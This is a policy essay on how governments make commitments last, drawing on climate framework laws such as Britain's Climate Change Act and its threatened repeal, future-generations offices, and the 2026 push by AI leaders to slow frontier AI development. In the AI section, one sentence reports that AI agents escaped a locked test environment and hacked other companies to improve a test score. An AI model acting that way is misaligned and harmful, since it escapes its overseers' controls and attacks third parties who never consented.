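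By then voters were constraining the leaders. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who favoured a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin in 2010, though his vote for the bank bailout also hurt him. Americans for Prosperity, a campaign group backed by the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch, was asking candidates to pledge opposition to any climate law that raised government revenue. The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in 2013 that the companies and environmentalists had bargained with each other in Washington while the Republican Party changed. When the deal reached the Senate, it had few organised supporters outside Washington.

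Cost surely explains part of the contrast with Nunn–Lugar, which took a few hundred million dollars from the Pentagon's budget and threatened no industry. A cap on emissions threatened several of the largest industries. Britain's agreement on its climate law was much firmer, but it too broke down in 2025, when the Conservatives promised to repeal the law.

### What AI leaders agree about

In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Two months later all three signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw little sense in a slowdown at the time because models could not yet act coherently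 on their own or carry out serious deception. That November, 28 countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit. They recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, without committing to any particular rule.

Agreement on a remedy moved closer after an accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools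 needed to slow automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division also signed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction within nine hours. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month.

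Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, turned the idea into an outline for legislation. It has five parts, listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026):

- Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
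- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Other company leaders spoke up within hours, but they did not all ask for the same thing (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Democrats who shared their fears often wanted much stricter measures, as Ro Khanna did (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

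| Person | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that builds AI, but no general pause |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with proof of safeguards at each threshold |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry-wide standards body and a global pact on human control |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Competitors review one another's models before release |
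| Ro Khanna, Democratic congressman | A halt to self-improving AI, with civil and criminal liability |
| Greg Casar, Democratic congressman | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI |
| David Sacks, adviser to President Trump | Companies slow down on their own, under existing product liability law |

Everyone in the table at least allows that a slowdown could be sensible. But a legislator could fully accept the danger and still vote against any bill one of the others wrote, as senators did with Kyoto.

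### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks, the former White House AI chief, accused Amodei and Altman of this in a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that because Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace, they could slow down without anybody's permission. He saw the proposed relief from antitrust law as cover for a cartel, and said that METR, the evaluation group Amodei had suggested, was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

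In November Sacks added that compliance is a fixed cost. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of yearly revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent from one that earns $50 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, argues that liability, unlike audits, grows with the harm a product does and would therefore cost the leading companies more. It criticises Amodei's September essay for leaving liability out.

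Amodei answers that last objection in his November essay. He wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with every safety rule, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The fixed-cost argument is strong against audits that apply to everybody but much weaker against the waiting period, which would mostly delay companies that already have a leading model. Congress could exempt small developers, although some of their models may be dangerous too, especially those that users can download and alter.

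AI companies can slow down voluntarily, but only for a limited time. Anthropic says it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The same Townhall column puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, Anthropic and OpenAI could not stop for much longer than four months before another company took the lead. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories gave this kind of competitive pressure as their reason for involving governments.

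Critics on the left fear a different kind of capture, in which the rules are too weak. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warn that companies would support a mild federal law to block stricter state ones. They point to Washington state, which passed a facial recognition law with Microsoft's support. The law left audits optional, while many campaigners had wanted to ban police from using the technology.

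Anthropic gave them some reason for concern in October 2026. The company had broadly opposed *preemption*, a federal rule that overrides state laws, but its draft safety bill included it. One of its senior policy officials then retreated from parts of the bill, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Amodei's November outline would leave states free to go further in most areas. Culpepper's work suggests that companies do best on details like these when the public isn't paying attention, so more public attention would probably help here.

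### Will AI become a party issue?

Democratic and Republican voters in the United States hold similar views on AI safety. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of each group supported mandatory safety tests before release in a 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, and that the two groups differed by five points or less on other questions. Political leaders' public statements are more divided. Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?* reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, while Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' request for regulation to a Trojan horse. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, told Curi that his party should attack the industry over its political money and data centres.

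Congress has not yet split cleanly along party lines, though. Before the November election, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, over a bill that would let the government block unsafe AI models. This account comes from Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a highly partisan article that credits Reuters for the details.

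State legislatures offer a longer record. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators around the start of 2022 and studied the passage of early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad cross-party support, partly because AI was not yet identified with either party. Sponsors could present a bill as a matter of insurance, for example, and avoid more divisive subjects such as policing. They could also call on academics whom both sides trusted. Cooperation became harder as AI became linked to issues already associated with one party, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from study groups to real restrictions. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited to take the survey responded, so the case studies are stronger evidence than the survey.

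Few experiments vary which party endorses an AI safety law. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial scheduled for August to November 2026, asks people to think about different parts of their identity and then divide $100 among organisations that deal with AI's effects. It does not test endorsements by politicians. The closest result is from DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), who had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party made it 28 per cent less persuasive. The experiment tested a chatbot, but human experts may similarly lose influence once people think those experts belong to the other side.

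### When experts agree and are wrong

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argue that agreement about extinction is suspect. They say that focusing on extinction, which looks like a neutral priority because almost everybody opposes it, draws attention away from harms such as discrimination and the energy used by data centres. They also argue that this focus suits AI companies, because a distant catastrophe does not threaten this year's profits, and that estimates of the probability of disaster are personal judgements presented as measurements.

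Their point about probabilities is fair, and the 2023 statement required nothing of its signatories. But the proposals of 2026 would delay products and let officials block them, and the July break-in had already happened. A company can also have selfish reasons for supporting a sound policy. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits in 1986. Critics suspected that it hoped to profit from substitutes. The limits still worked, and the ozone layer is recovering.

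Experts with no commercial interest can also be wrong. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu in New Jersey, leading American scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed a rare paralysis. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited for signs that the virus was spreading. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories kept the equivalent decisions about AI separate. They asked for the means to slow its development but left open whether anyone should use them.

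## Binding later governments through targets, duties and independent advisers

Party leaders who agree on a policy eventually leave office or change their minds, so a government that wants its policy to last may try to make it hard to abandon, and may also need to bind itself. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account of time inconsistency in 1977, using a flood plain as one example. The government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But people can see that once houses are there, building defences will be better than letting the houses flood, so they move in and the government pays for the defences.

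Let $g$ be what a government would gain by breaking a promise when the time comes, and $k$ what it would lose by doing so. People who can estimate both will believe the promise only if

$$k \ge g$$

On the flood plain, $k$ is close to zero. A law against building there would remove the temptation. Where that is impossible, a government can raise $k$, for example by handing a decision to an independent body or by requiring ministers to explain a broken promise to parliament or defend it in court.

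A newly elected government may gain more than its predecessor from dropping a policy, because it may never have wanted the policy. This is not time inconsistency in the strict sense, since nobody has changed their mind, but the same inequality applies. The chance of repeal at an election is the chance that the winner's $g$ exceeds $k$. If that chance is 10 per cent at each of five elections, the policy survives all five with probability

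$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

If institutions reduce the chance to 2 per cent, the probability of survival rises to $0.98^5$, or about 0.90.

The difference can decide whether a policy works. Suppose a company is thinking of building a heat pump factory for £100 million. The factory will earn £130 million if a rule phasing out gas boilers lasts through all five elections, and £30 million if it doesn't. To expect to break even, the company needs the rule to have a 70 per cent chance of lasting, so it builds in the second case but not in the first. Without the factory, heat pumps stay expensive, and the next government has more to gain from scrapping the rule.

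The risk of repeal varies from one election to the next. A policy has about a 59 per cent chance of surviving five elections if the risk is 10 per cent at each, but also if it is zero at the first four and 41 per cent at the fifth. A long period without a serious threat of repeal is therefore weak evidence that a policy is secure.

### The example of central banks

Central bank independence is the standard example of a commitment that works. A government wants businesses and workers to expect low inflation, because they will then settle for modest increases in prices and wages. Once they have, the government is tempted to cut interest rates before an election, which creates jobs for a while and inflation later. Businesses and workers learn to expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Independent central bankers do not face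 elections, so they have less to gain from cutting rates in this way.

In May 1997 Britain's new Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Ministers still set the inflation target, now 2 per cent, and the governor must explain any miss of more than one percentage point in a public letter. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that inflation since the 1950s had been lower in those with more independent central banks, with no obvious loss of growth or jobs.

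Long-term risks seldom suit this arrangement so well. A central bank has one main target, which statisticians measure every month, and interest rate changes have most of their effect on it within about two years. The public can therefore tell fairly soon whether the bank is doing its job. A country can count its carbon emissions too, but it cannot see how its own cuts have affected the climate, which depends on what every country does over decades. Cutting emissions also involves choices that legislatures are reluctant to leave to experts, such as who pays for new boilers and whether farmers keep fewer cattle. Pandemics and frontier AI don't have an agreed numerical target.

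### How the Climate Change Act works

A *framework law* sets long-term goals, duties and review procedures, and leaves specific measures to later decisions. Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008* was among the first climate framework laws. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) counts 69 countries with such a law, up from four in 2008.

The idea came from Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, who drafted a bill in early 2005 because they thought the government's climate plan was poor. Labour ministers resisted it. That December David Cameron became leader of the Conservatives, who had just lost their third election in a row, and used the environment to improve the party's image. In September 2006 he endorsed the campaign and published his own draft bill. According to a former aide, the environment secretary David Miliband said Labour could not be the only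 major party against a bill. The government announced one in November 2006. In October 2008, 465 MPs supported it and five opposed it.

The Act requires the responsible minister to ensure that Britain's net greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 are a set percentage below their 1990 level. Theresa May's Conservative government raised that percentage from 80 to 100, or "net zero", in 2019. A minister can change it by order, but normally only after significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy. The minister must first take independent advice, publish reasons for any departure from it, and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament.

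A target for 2050 puts little pressure on a minister who expects to be in office for two years. The Act therefore also requires *carbon budgets*, which are limits on the country's total emissions over five years. The government must set each budget about twelve years before it begins, with Parliament's approval.

| Period | Year set | Party in government | Cut from 1990 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 2009 | Labour | 25% |
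| 2013–17 | 2009 | Labour | 31% |
| 2018–22 | 2009 | Labour | 37% |
| 2023–27 | 2011 | Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition | 51% |
| 2028–32 | 2016 | Conservative | 57% |
| 2033–37 | 2021 | Conservative | 78% |
| 2038–42 | 2026 | Labour | about 87% |

Setting limits so far ahead gives businesses time to plan, but it also makes it easy for politicians to set ambitious limits that others will have to meet. Britain will hold at least two more general elections before the last of these periods begins, so most of the work will fall to politicians who had no part in setting the limit. To counter this, section 14 requires ministers to publish their policies for meeting a new budget "as soon as is reasonably practicable". That wording leaves plenty of room for delay, and the government took 15 months to publish its plan after Parliament approved the fifth budget in 2016.

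The Climate Change Committee, a panel of independent experts with its own staff, recommends the level of each budget. Section 36 requires it to report to Parliament every year on the country's progress, and section 37 requires ministers to respond to its points by 15 October, though they need not accept them. Cameron had wanted the committee to set the targets itself, which would have made it more like a central bank, but the Labour government refused.

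The Act does not fine ministers who miss a target, so enforcement depends on embarrassment and the courts. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan for the sixth budget was unlawful because it did not explain in enough detail how the policies would meet the target. Ministers published a new plan in March 2023, and in May 2024 the court found that one unlawful too. A different government published a third in October 2025. The judges could make ministers write a better plan but left the choice of policies to them.

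All these duties make it harder for a government to drift away from the target unnoticed. They do much less to stop a government that is willing to abandon the target openly, because the British Parliament can repeal any law by a simple majority.

### What insiders thought of the Act

For *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (2018), Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan interviewed 33 politicians, officials, business representatives and other experts. Most thought the Act had changed how Westminster dealt with climate policy. The annual reports and five-year carbon budgets kept the subject regularly on the agenda, and opposition MPs, who have no civil servants, could rely on the committee's analysis. Several interviewees said the Act had done little for the wider public debate, which remained bad-tempered.

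The interviewees described several occasions when the Act protected policy from a reluctant government. The most serious came in 2011, when the Treasury led opposition to the fourth carbon budget. The chancellor, George Osborne, told the Conservative conference that Britain would not save the planet by putting itself out of business. The opponents won a promise to review the budget later, but Parliament passed it at the level the committee had recommended. At the review, the committee stood by its advice and the government agreed.

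Owen Paterson, who was sceptical about climate change, became environment secretary in 2012, while his department was preparing its first programme for adapting to a warmer climate. A former official of the department recalled that Paterson's reluctance made a lot of extra work. But the Climate Change Act required the programme, and the department published it in 2013. Another former official said civil servants could simply tell a reluctant minister that meeting the targets was the law.

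The interviewees disagreed about how much protection this gave. One said the Act was the only reason Britain had kept to its emissions path. Another complained that the government supported the Act but had scrapped almost all the policies meant to implement it. In 2015, for example, ministers cancelled a £1 billion carbon capture competition and cut subsidies for solar power. The Act allowed this because it binds governments to an emissions total, not to particular policies. An interviewee from the energy industry said that companies base their decisions more on actual policies than on a distant legal target. *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (2021), a later article by the same researchers, also reports this disagreement over policy certainty and backsliding.

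Nearly all of the 33 had helped to create the Act, worked under it or lobbied about it, so they may have been inclined to think it important. Their confidence in its political support now looks misplaced. Most were sure that no main party had a majority for repeal, and even critics guessed that only about 25 MPs, perhaps somewhat more, would vote against it. Fankhauser and colleagues noted that their findings seemed to contradict academics who had been warning since 2013, correctly as it turned out, that the consensus was fraying.

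### Germany, Ireland and New Zealand

Framework laws in other countries have had similar strengths and weaknesses. For *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024), Averchenkova, Higham and colleagues interviewed 73 experts on the laws of Germany, Ireland and New Zealand. They concluded that such laws can help prevent backsliding on long-term goals, but that interim targets and practical measures need more protection than the laws provide. They also warned that an ambitious law can create a false sense of comfort, and that campaigners find it harder to mobilise people around implementing a law than around passing one.

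The courts had a larger effect in Germany than in Britain. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that Germany's 2019 climate law was partly unconstitutional. The law allowed such high emissions before 2030 that later governments would have had to restrict people's freedom drastically to make up for them. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55 to 65 per cent below 1990 levels and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In Ireland, the Supreme Court struck down the government's climate plan in 2020 because it was too vague, which helped bring about a stronger law the following year.

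All three countries have since run into the problem the interviewees described:

- Germany's law originally set annual limits for each sector, such as transport, and required the responsible ministry to propose immediate measures if its sector exceeded them. After transport repeatedly did so, parliament loosened the rule in 2024. The government now has to act only if projections show the country as a whole overshooting for two years in a row.
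- New Zealand's cabinet decided in October 2025 to lower the 2050 target for cutting methane, most of which comes from livestock, from 24–47 per cent to 14–24 per cent. The following month it announced that the country's independent climate commission would no longer advise on plans for reducing emissions.
- Ireland kept its target of a 51 per cent cut between 2018 and 2030, but its environment agency projected in May 2025 that the country would achieve 23 per cent at most.

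None of the three repealed its law. New Zealand's experience is the most worrying for anyone relying on consensus to protect a target, because its parliament had passed the law in 2019 with only one vote against.

### The end of the British consensus

On 2 October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if they won the next election. Their leader, Kemi Badenoch, called the law "nonsensical", while Theresa May called the plan a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*). In *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), the party blames the Act for expensive energy and the decline of manufacturing. It proposes to abolish the Climate Change Committee and replace the Act with a strategy that puts cheap energy first, though Britain would stay in the Paris climate agreement. Claire Coutinho, the shadow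 energy secretary, had written of an "unwavering commitment" to the targets eighteen months earlier, when she was energy secretary.

Reform UK, the right-wing populist party that was leading the polls at the time, also wants to abandon net zero. Its deputy leader, Richard Tice, said in an interview for Paul's *Reform 'will scrap net zero department' if it wins next election* that net zero would be "for the dustbin". He has also promised a "Great Repeal Act" for laws that harm the national interest, according to Bennett's *Richard Tice pledges to end net zero 'madness' to reindustrialise Britain*. Reform UK's *Our Pledges To You* focuses on bills and promises to remove carbon and policy costs that it puts at £170 a year per household. A Reform government could scrap a department without new legislation, but it would have to repeal or amend the Climate Change Act to abandon the 2050 target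 lawfully.

The seventh carbon budget was the first to reach Parliament after this change. On 2 June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, proposed limiting emissions to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2038 and 2042, as the committee had advised. This averages 107 million tonnes a year, about 87 per cent below the 1990 level. Three weeks later the House of Lords voted 61 to 60 to express regret about the budget's effect on energy prices and industry (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026), but the vote did not block the budget.

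The House of Commons approved the carbon budget on 24 June by 329 votes to 93. All 85 Conservatives and all six Reform MPs who voted opposed it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The climate minister, Katie White (2026), opened the debate by telling MPs that it was the hottest June day ever recorded. ECIU's *Analysis* points out that the sixth budget passed in 2021 without even a full Commons debate.

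As its designers intended, the Act obliged the government to put a long-term target to a vote by the end of June, during an energy price shock caused by war in Iran, when ministers might have preferred to wait. But the target passed because Labour has a large majority. A government led by either party that opposed the target could have set a much weaker one, or none.

The House of Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee said in September 2026 that the political consensus "has broken down". It attributes this to high gas prices and the cost of living, which people wrongly blamed on the move to clean energy. Higher bills surely made the subject more attractive to the Act's opponents. But the committee also notes that about a third of the remaining emissions cuts depend on households buying products such as electric cars and heat pumps. Most of the earlier cuts came from power stations,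 and people could ignore them. The consensus may have been strong partly because the policy had not yet required much of voters, in which case cheaper gas would not fully restore it.

Other Labour decisions have made the commitment less convincing. The Environmental Audit Committee criticised proposals to expand airports and charge electric cars by the mile. It said such choices make net zero look like a "conditional ambition rather than a binding national obligation" (report summarised in Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*).

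The Act has survived five general elections, in 2010, 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2024. Even a law with a 10 per cent risk of repeal at each election would survive all five more often than not. More importantly, no party with a realistic chance of governing wanted to repeal the Act at any of them, so those elections barely tested it. The next election, due by August 2029, will be the first in which two large parties want to abandon its main target.

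A government elected on a promise of repeal could probably repeal the law within about two years. It would need to pass a bill through both Houses, but by convention the Lords do not block manifesto commitments, and they can delay most bills for only about a year. Estelle Dehon, a climate barrister quoted by Carbon Brief, argues that repeal without a similar replacement would breach Britain's obligations under climate treaties and human rights law. Britain's trade agreement with the European Union also contains rules against weakening climate protection. The Conservatives reply that the Paris Agreement does not require targets in domestic law. Foreign commitments increase $k$, though a government that has just won an election on the issue may be prepared to accept that.

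### What did the Act cause?

British emissions fell by 41 per cent between 1990 and 2016 while the economy grew by more than 65 per cent. Much of that fall was unrelated to the Act. Power companies switched from coal to gas in the 1990s, heavy industry declined, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced demand for energy. Fankhauser and colleagues say the country met its first two carbon budgets with relative ease, which suggests the budgets required little action.

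The Act most plausibly had an effect on electricity. The share from low-carbon sources rose from 20 per cent in 2008 to 45 per cent in 2016. One interviewee credited the Act with the whole increase, while others partly credited a European Union directive on renewable energy. The Act may have made ministers more willing to subsidise wind farms, but the European rules would have pushed them in the same direction without it.

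A more basic difficulty is that the agreement that produced the Act could also have produced climate policy without it. A parliament that voted 465 to 5 for binding targets would very likely have acted on climate change even without the bill. The economist Adam Posen made a similar objection to research on central banks in the 1990s. Where powerful groups, especially in finance, strongly oppose inflation, governments tend both to create independent central banks and to keep inflation low, so a correlation between the two does not show that independence caused low inflation.

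Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) studied climate laws in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. After controlling for other influences on emissions, they found that each new law reduced a country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78 per cent a year in its first three years and by 1.79 per cent a year after that. But countries usually pass climate laws when they are becoming more concerned about the climate, and that concern would reduce emissions anyway. The estimates also cover climate laws of all kinds, so they are only weak evidence about the effect of framework laws.

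The most convincing evidence comes from occasions when a British government wanted to do less and the law constrained it. Without the Act, the Treasury would probably have got a weaker target in 2011, and no court could have sent ministers' plans back for being too vague. However, these successes concern targets and plans. The Act did not stop Rishi Sunak from postponing the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035 in September 2023. It seems to have preserved Britain's ambitions through some difficult years and reduced emissions, but by less than its admirers believe.

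### The case against binding

A commitment that protects good policy can also make mistakes harder to correct. One critic told Fankhauser and colleagues that the Act was deliberately designed to make it very difficult to correct the country's path. The most serious mistake may be how the Act counts emissions. It includes only those produced in Britain, so if a chemical plant closes and Britain imports the chemicals instead, the country appears to have made progress even though global emissions may have risen. This criticism features prominently in the Conservative briefing, and it is fair.

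The party's other main objection is that the Act weakens democratic control by giving power to an unelected committee and the courts. This is much less convincing as applied to the committee, because ministers can reject its advice and often do. It is also an awkward argument for the Conservatives, who once wanted the committee to have more power. On the courts, the party cites legal challenges to the HS2 railway, a third runway at Heathrow and the national roads programme. The challengers eventually lost all three cases, though lawsuits still cause delay and expense.

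A better democratic objection is that MPs vote on a carbon budget before they have seen the policies for meeting it. Sunak proposed in 2023 that Parliament should consider the two together. For the seventh budget, Miliband promised to publish an assessment of the costs and benefits before the vote, but to publish the detailed plan only as soon as practicable afterwards. Voting before seeing the plan makes it easy to approve a demanding target, and voters who later object to the measures can reasonably say that nobody asked them. Publishing a draft plan first would make some budgets harder to pass, but those that did pass would probably have firmer support.

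A commitment should therefore be strong enough to withstand ordinary political pressure, but not so strong that a government can't abandon it when it proves a serious error. Suppose a government breaks its promise whenever the gain exceeds $k$. It would gain 3 units in an ordinary year, when it only wants to please voters, and 10 if the promise has turned out to be a serious error. If $k$ is 2, it breaks the promise in both cases, and if $k$ is 12, it keeps it in both. A value of 5 gives the best result, because the government then breaks the promise only when it has a good reason. Susanne Lohmann worked out a full version of this argument for central banks in 1992. British law similarly lets the Treasury overrule the Bank of England on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, though it has never done so.

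Politicians can also gain a great deal by abandoning a sound but unpopular policy, such as a climate target during an energy crisis. A fixed penalty for abandoning a policy cannot separate this case from a real mistake. Review clauses try to do so by specifying acceptable reasons for a change. The Climate Change Act does not allow ministers to change the 2050 percentage because an election is approaching or because the target is expensive to meet. If net zero turned out to be far more expensive than expected, a government would need a new Act of Parliament to lower the percentage for that reason alone. However, ministers must consider the state of the economy, the public finances and fuel poverty when they set each carbon budget.

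Reviews allow a policy to be corrected, but they also give its opponents a chance to weaken it. The British review of the fourth budget left the target intact, largely because the committee had the standing to say that nothing important had changed. Germany's 2024 revision relaxed a rule that had become inconvenient for one ministry. The interviewee who suggested being "predictably flexible" proposed reducing this danger by fixing the conditions for a change in advance. For example, a law could require the government to review solar subsidies once solar power reaches a certain share of the market or its costs fall by a certain amount. Rules for frontier AI would need to be reviewed much more often than every five years, and advisers such as the government institutes that test AI models would first have to agree on what to measure.

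## Offices that speak for future generations

The Climate Change Committee advises on a single problem, but a few countries have given an office the much wider job of speaking inside government for people who cannot yet vote. Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, made the case for this to the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, in early 2026. He argued that its elected members also speak for the about 360,000 people who will be born in Wales over the next twenty years, according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*. Unlike farmers, people who will be born in 2050 cannot complain to the politicians who neglect them now, so those politicians will hear no objection unless someone has the job of objecting for them.

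Offices that speak for future generations differ most in what they can do when a government ignores them. The strongest can delay or block a law. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, can sometimes bring a case to court. A commissioner may only be able to advise, and a parliamentary committee can hold hearings and publish reports.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales | Finland |
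|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Commission for Future Generations | Ombudsman for Future Generations | Future Generations Commissioner | Committee for the Future |
| Legal basis | Knesset Law, as amended in 2001 | Ombudsman law, as amended in 2007 | Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 | Parliament's rules, permanent since 2000 |
| Strongest power | Delay bills | Investigate, and turn to the Constitutional Court | Review public bodies and recommend changes | Hold hearings and report |
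| Resources | Knesset members thought it cost too much | Four staff after 2012 | About £1.6 million a year | 17 MPs and a small secretariat |
| Recorded effects | Mostly informal pressure on bills | Limited influence on legislation | Changes to procurement and internal planning, and a disputed role in stopping a motorway | Regular debate, but no clear effect on laws |
| Fate | Ended in 2006 | Merged into a general office in 2012 | Still operating | Still operating |

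### Israel: a power too awkward to use

The Israeli commission was part of the parliament, the Knesset, and a judge, Shlomo Shoham, ran it for its only term. Shoham could examine any bill, attach an opinion to it and take part in committee discussions. The World Future Council (2016) adds that the commission could initiate bills. Its most significant power, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), was the right to be given enough time to prepare an opinion. A delay can stop a bill from passing when a session is about to end or a budget has a deadline. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's view that this right amounted to an informal veto.

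Shoham rarely used his power to delay a bill, because doing so risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". When he did use it, he acted behind the scenes. The commission's influence is therefore hard to trace, especially since a sponsor who softens a bill to avoid a delay has no reason to announce it.

The commission closed when Shoham's term ended in 2006. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development cites a study by Teschner, of the Knesset's research centre, that attributes the closure to the commission's cost and to a feeling among Knesset members that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that it had blurred the line between providing facts and deciding what was morally good or bad, and objected to interference by "an external party".

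### Hungary: one ombudsman among several

Hungary's parliament created its ombudsman for future generations by amending an existing law in December 2007, according to the National Council for Sustainable Development's *Institutions*. The first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, led an independent office. Tóth Ambrusné (2010) describes its powers as strong and very specific in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*. The office lasted in that form for less than four years. Under the new constitution, it became part of a single ombudsman's office on 1 January 2012. Fülöp's post became a deputy's post with a staff of four, according to the research project Converge.

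The deputy can no longer take a case to the Constitutional Court alone. Under the Hungarian Parliament's *Act CXI of 2011* (2011), the deputy proposes a case to the chief commissioner, who must either bring it or explain the refusal in the annual report to parliament. This makes the deputy less independent, though refusals become public.

Converge found that the ombudsman had limited influence on legislation, a disappointing result for an office with strong powers. But the reduced office has still been of some use. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit, partly because the state has a duty to preserve groundwater for future generations. The president had referred the law to the court, and the deputy ombudsman had warned against it. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights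 Ombudsman*, concludes that the Hungarian model still influences environmental protection.

### Wales: a coach with a small budget

The Welsh Act requires 55 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, to set objectives that serve seven national goals and to consider the long-term effects of what they do. Ministers appoint a commissioner for seven years to guard the interests of future generations (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). Sophie Howe held the post from 2016, and Walker took over in 2023.

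The commissioner's strongest power is to review a public body under section 20 of the Act. The body has to cooperate and respond to the recommendations, but it can reject them if it has a good reason. Walker told a Senedd committee that this was "the weakest type of Commissioner role". The deputy commissioner compared the role to that of a coach, in contrast to the Welsh Language Commissioner, who can enforce legal standards. The economist Calvin Jones pointed out that the office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or about £1 for every £19,000.

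That evidence comes from the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the most thorough official review of the Act so far. It found mixed progress and little sign of system-wide change. The Auditor General had similarly concluded in 2025 that the Act was changing conversations and some long-term planning, but that some public bodies gave it little or no explicit consideration. Several witnesses, including Howe, said it was difficult to prove that the Act had caused any particular decision.

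### Did the Act stop a motorway?

The cancellation of the M4 relief road is the most prominent decision for which the Act's supporters claim some credit. The Welsh Government wanted to build a 14-mile motorway south of Newport, across the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels. Howe's *Proof of evidence* to the public inquiry argued that the road was not in the best interests of future generations. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, and Howe welcomed the decision (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road* reports that Walker said in October 2026 that the Act had helped to protect natural habitats and prevent huge costs.

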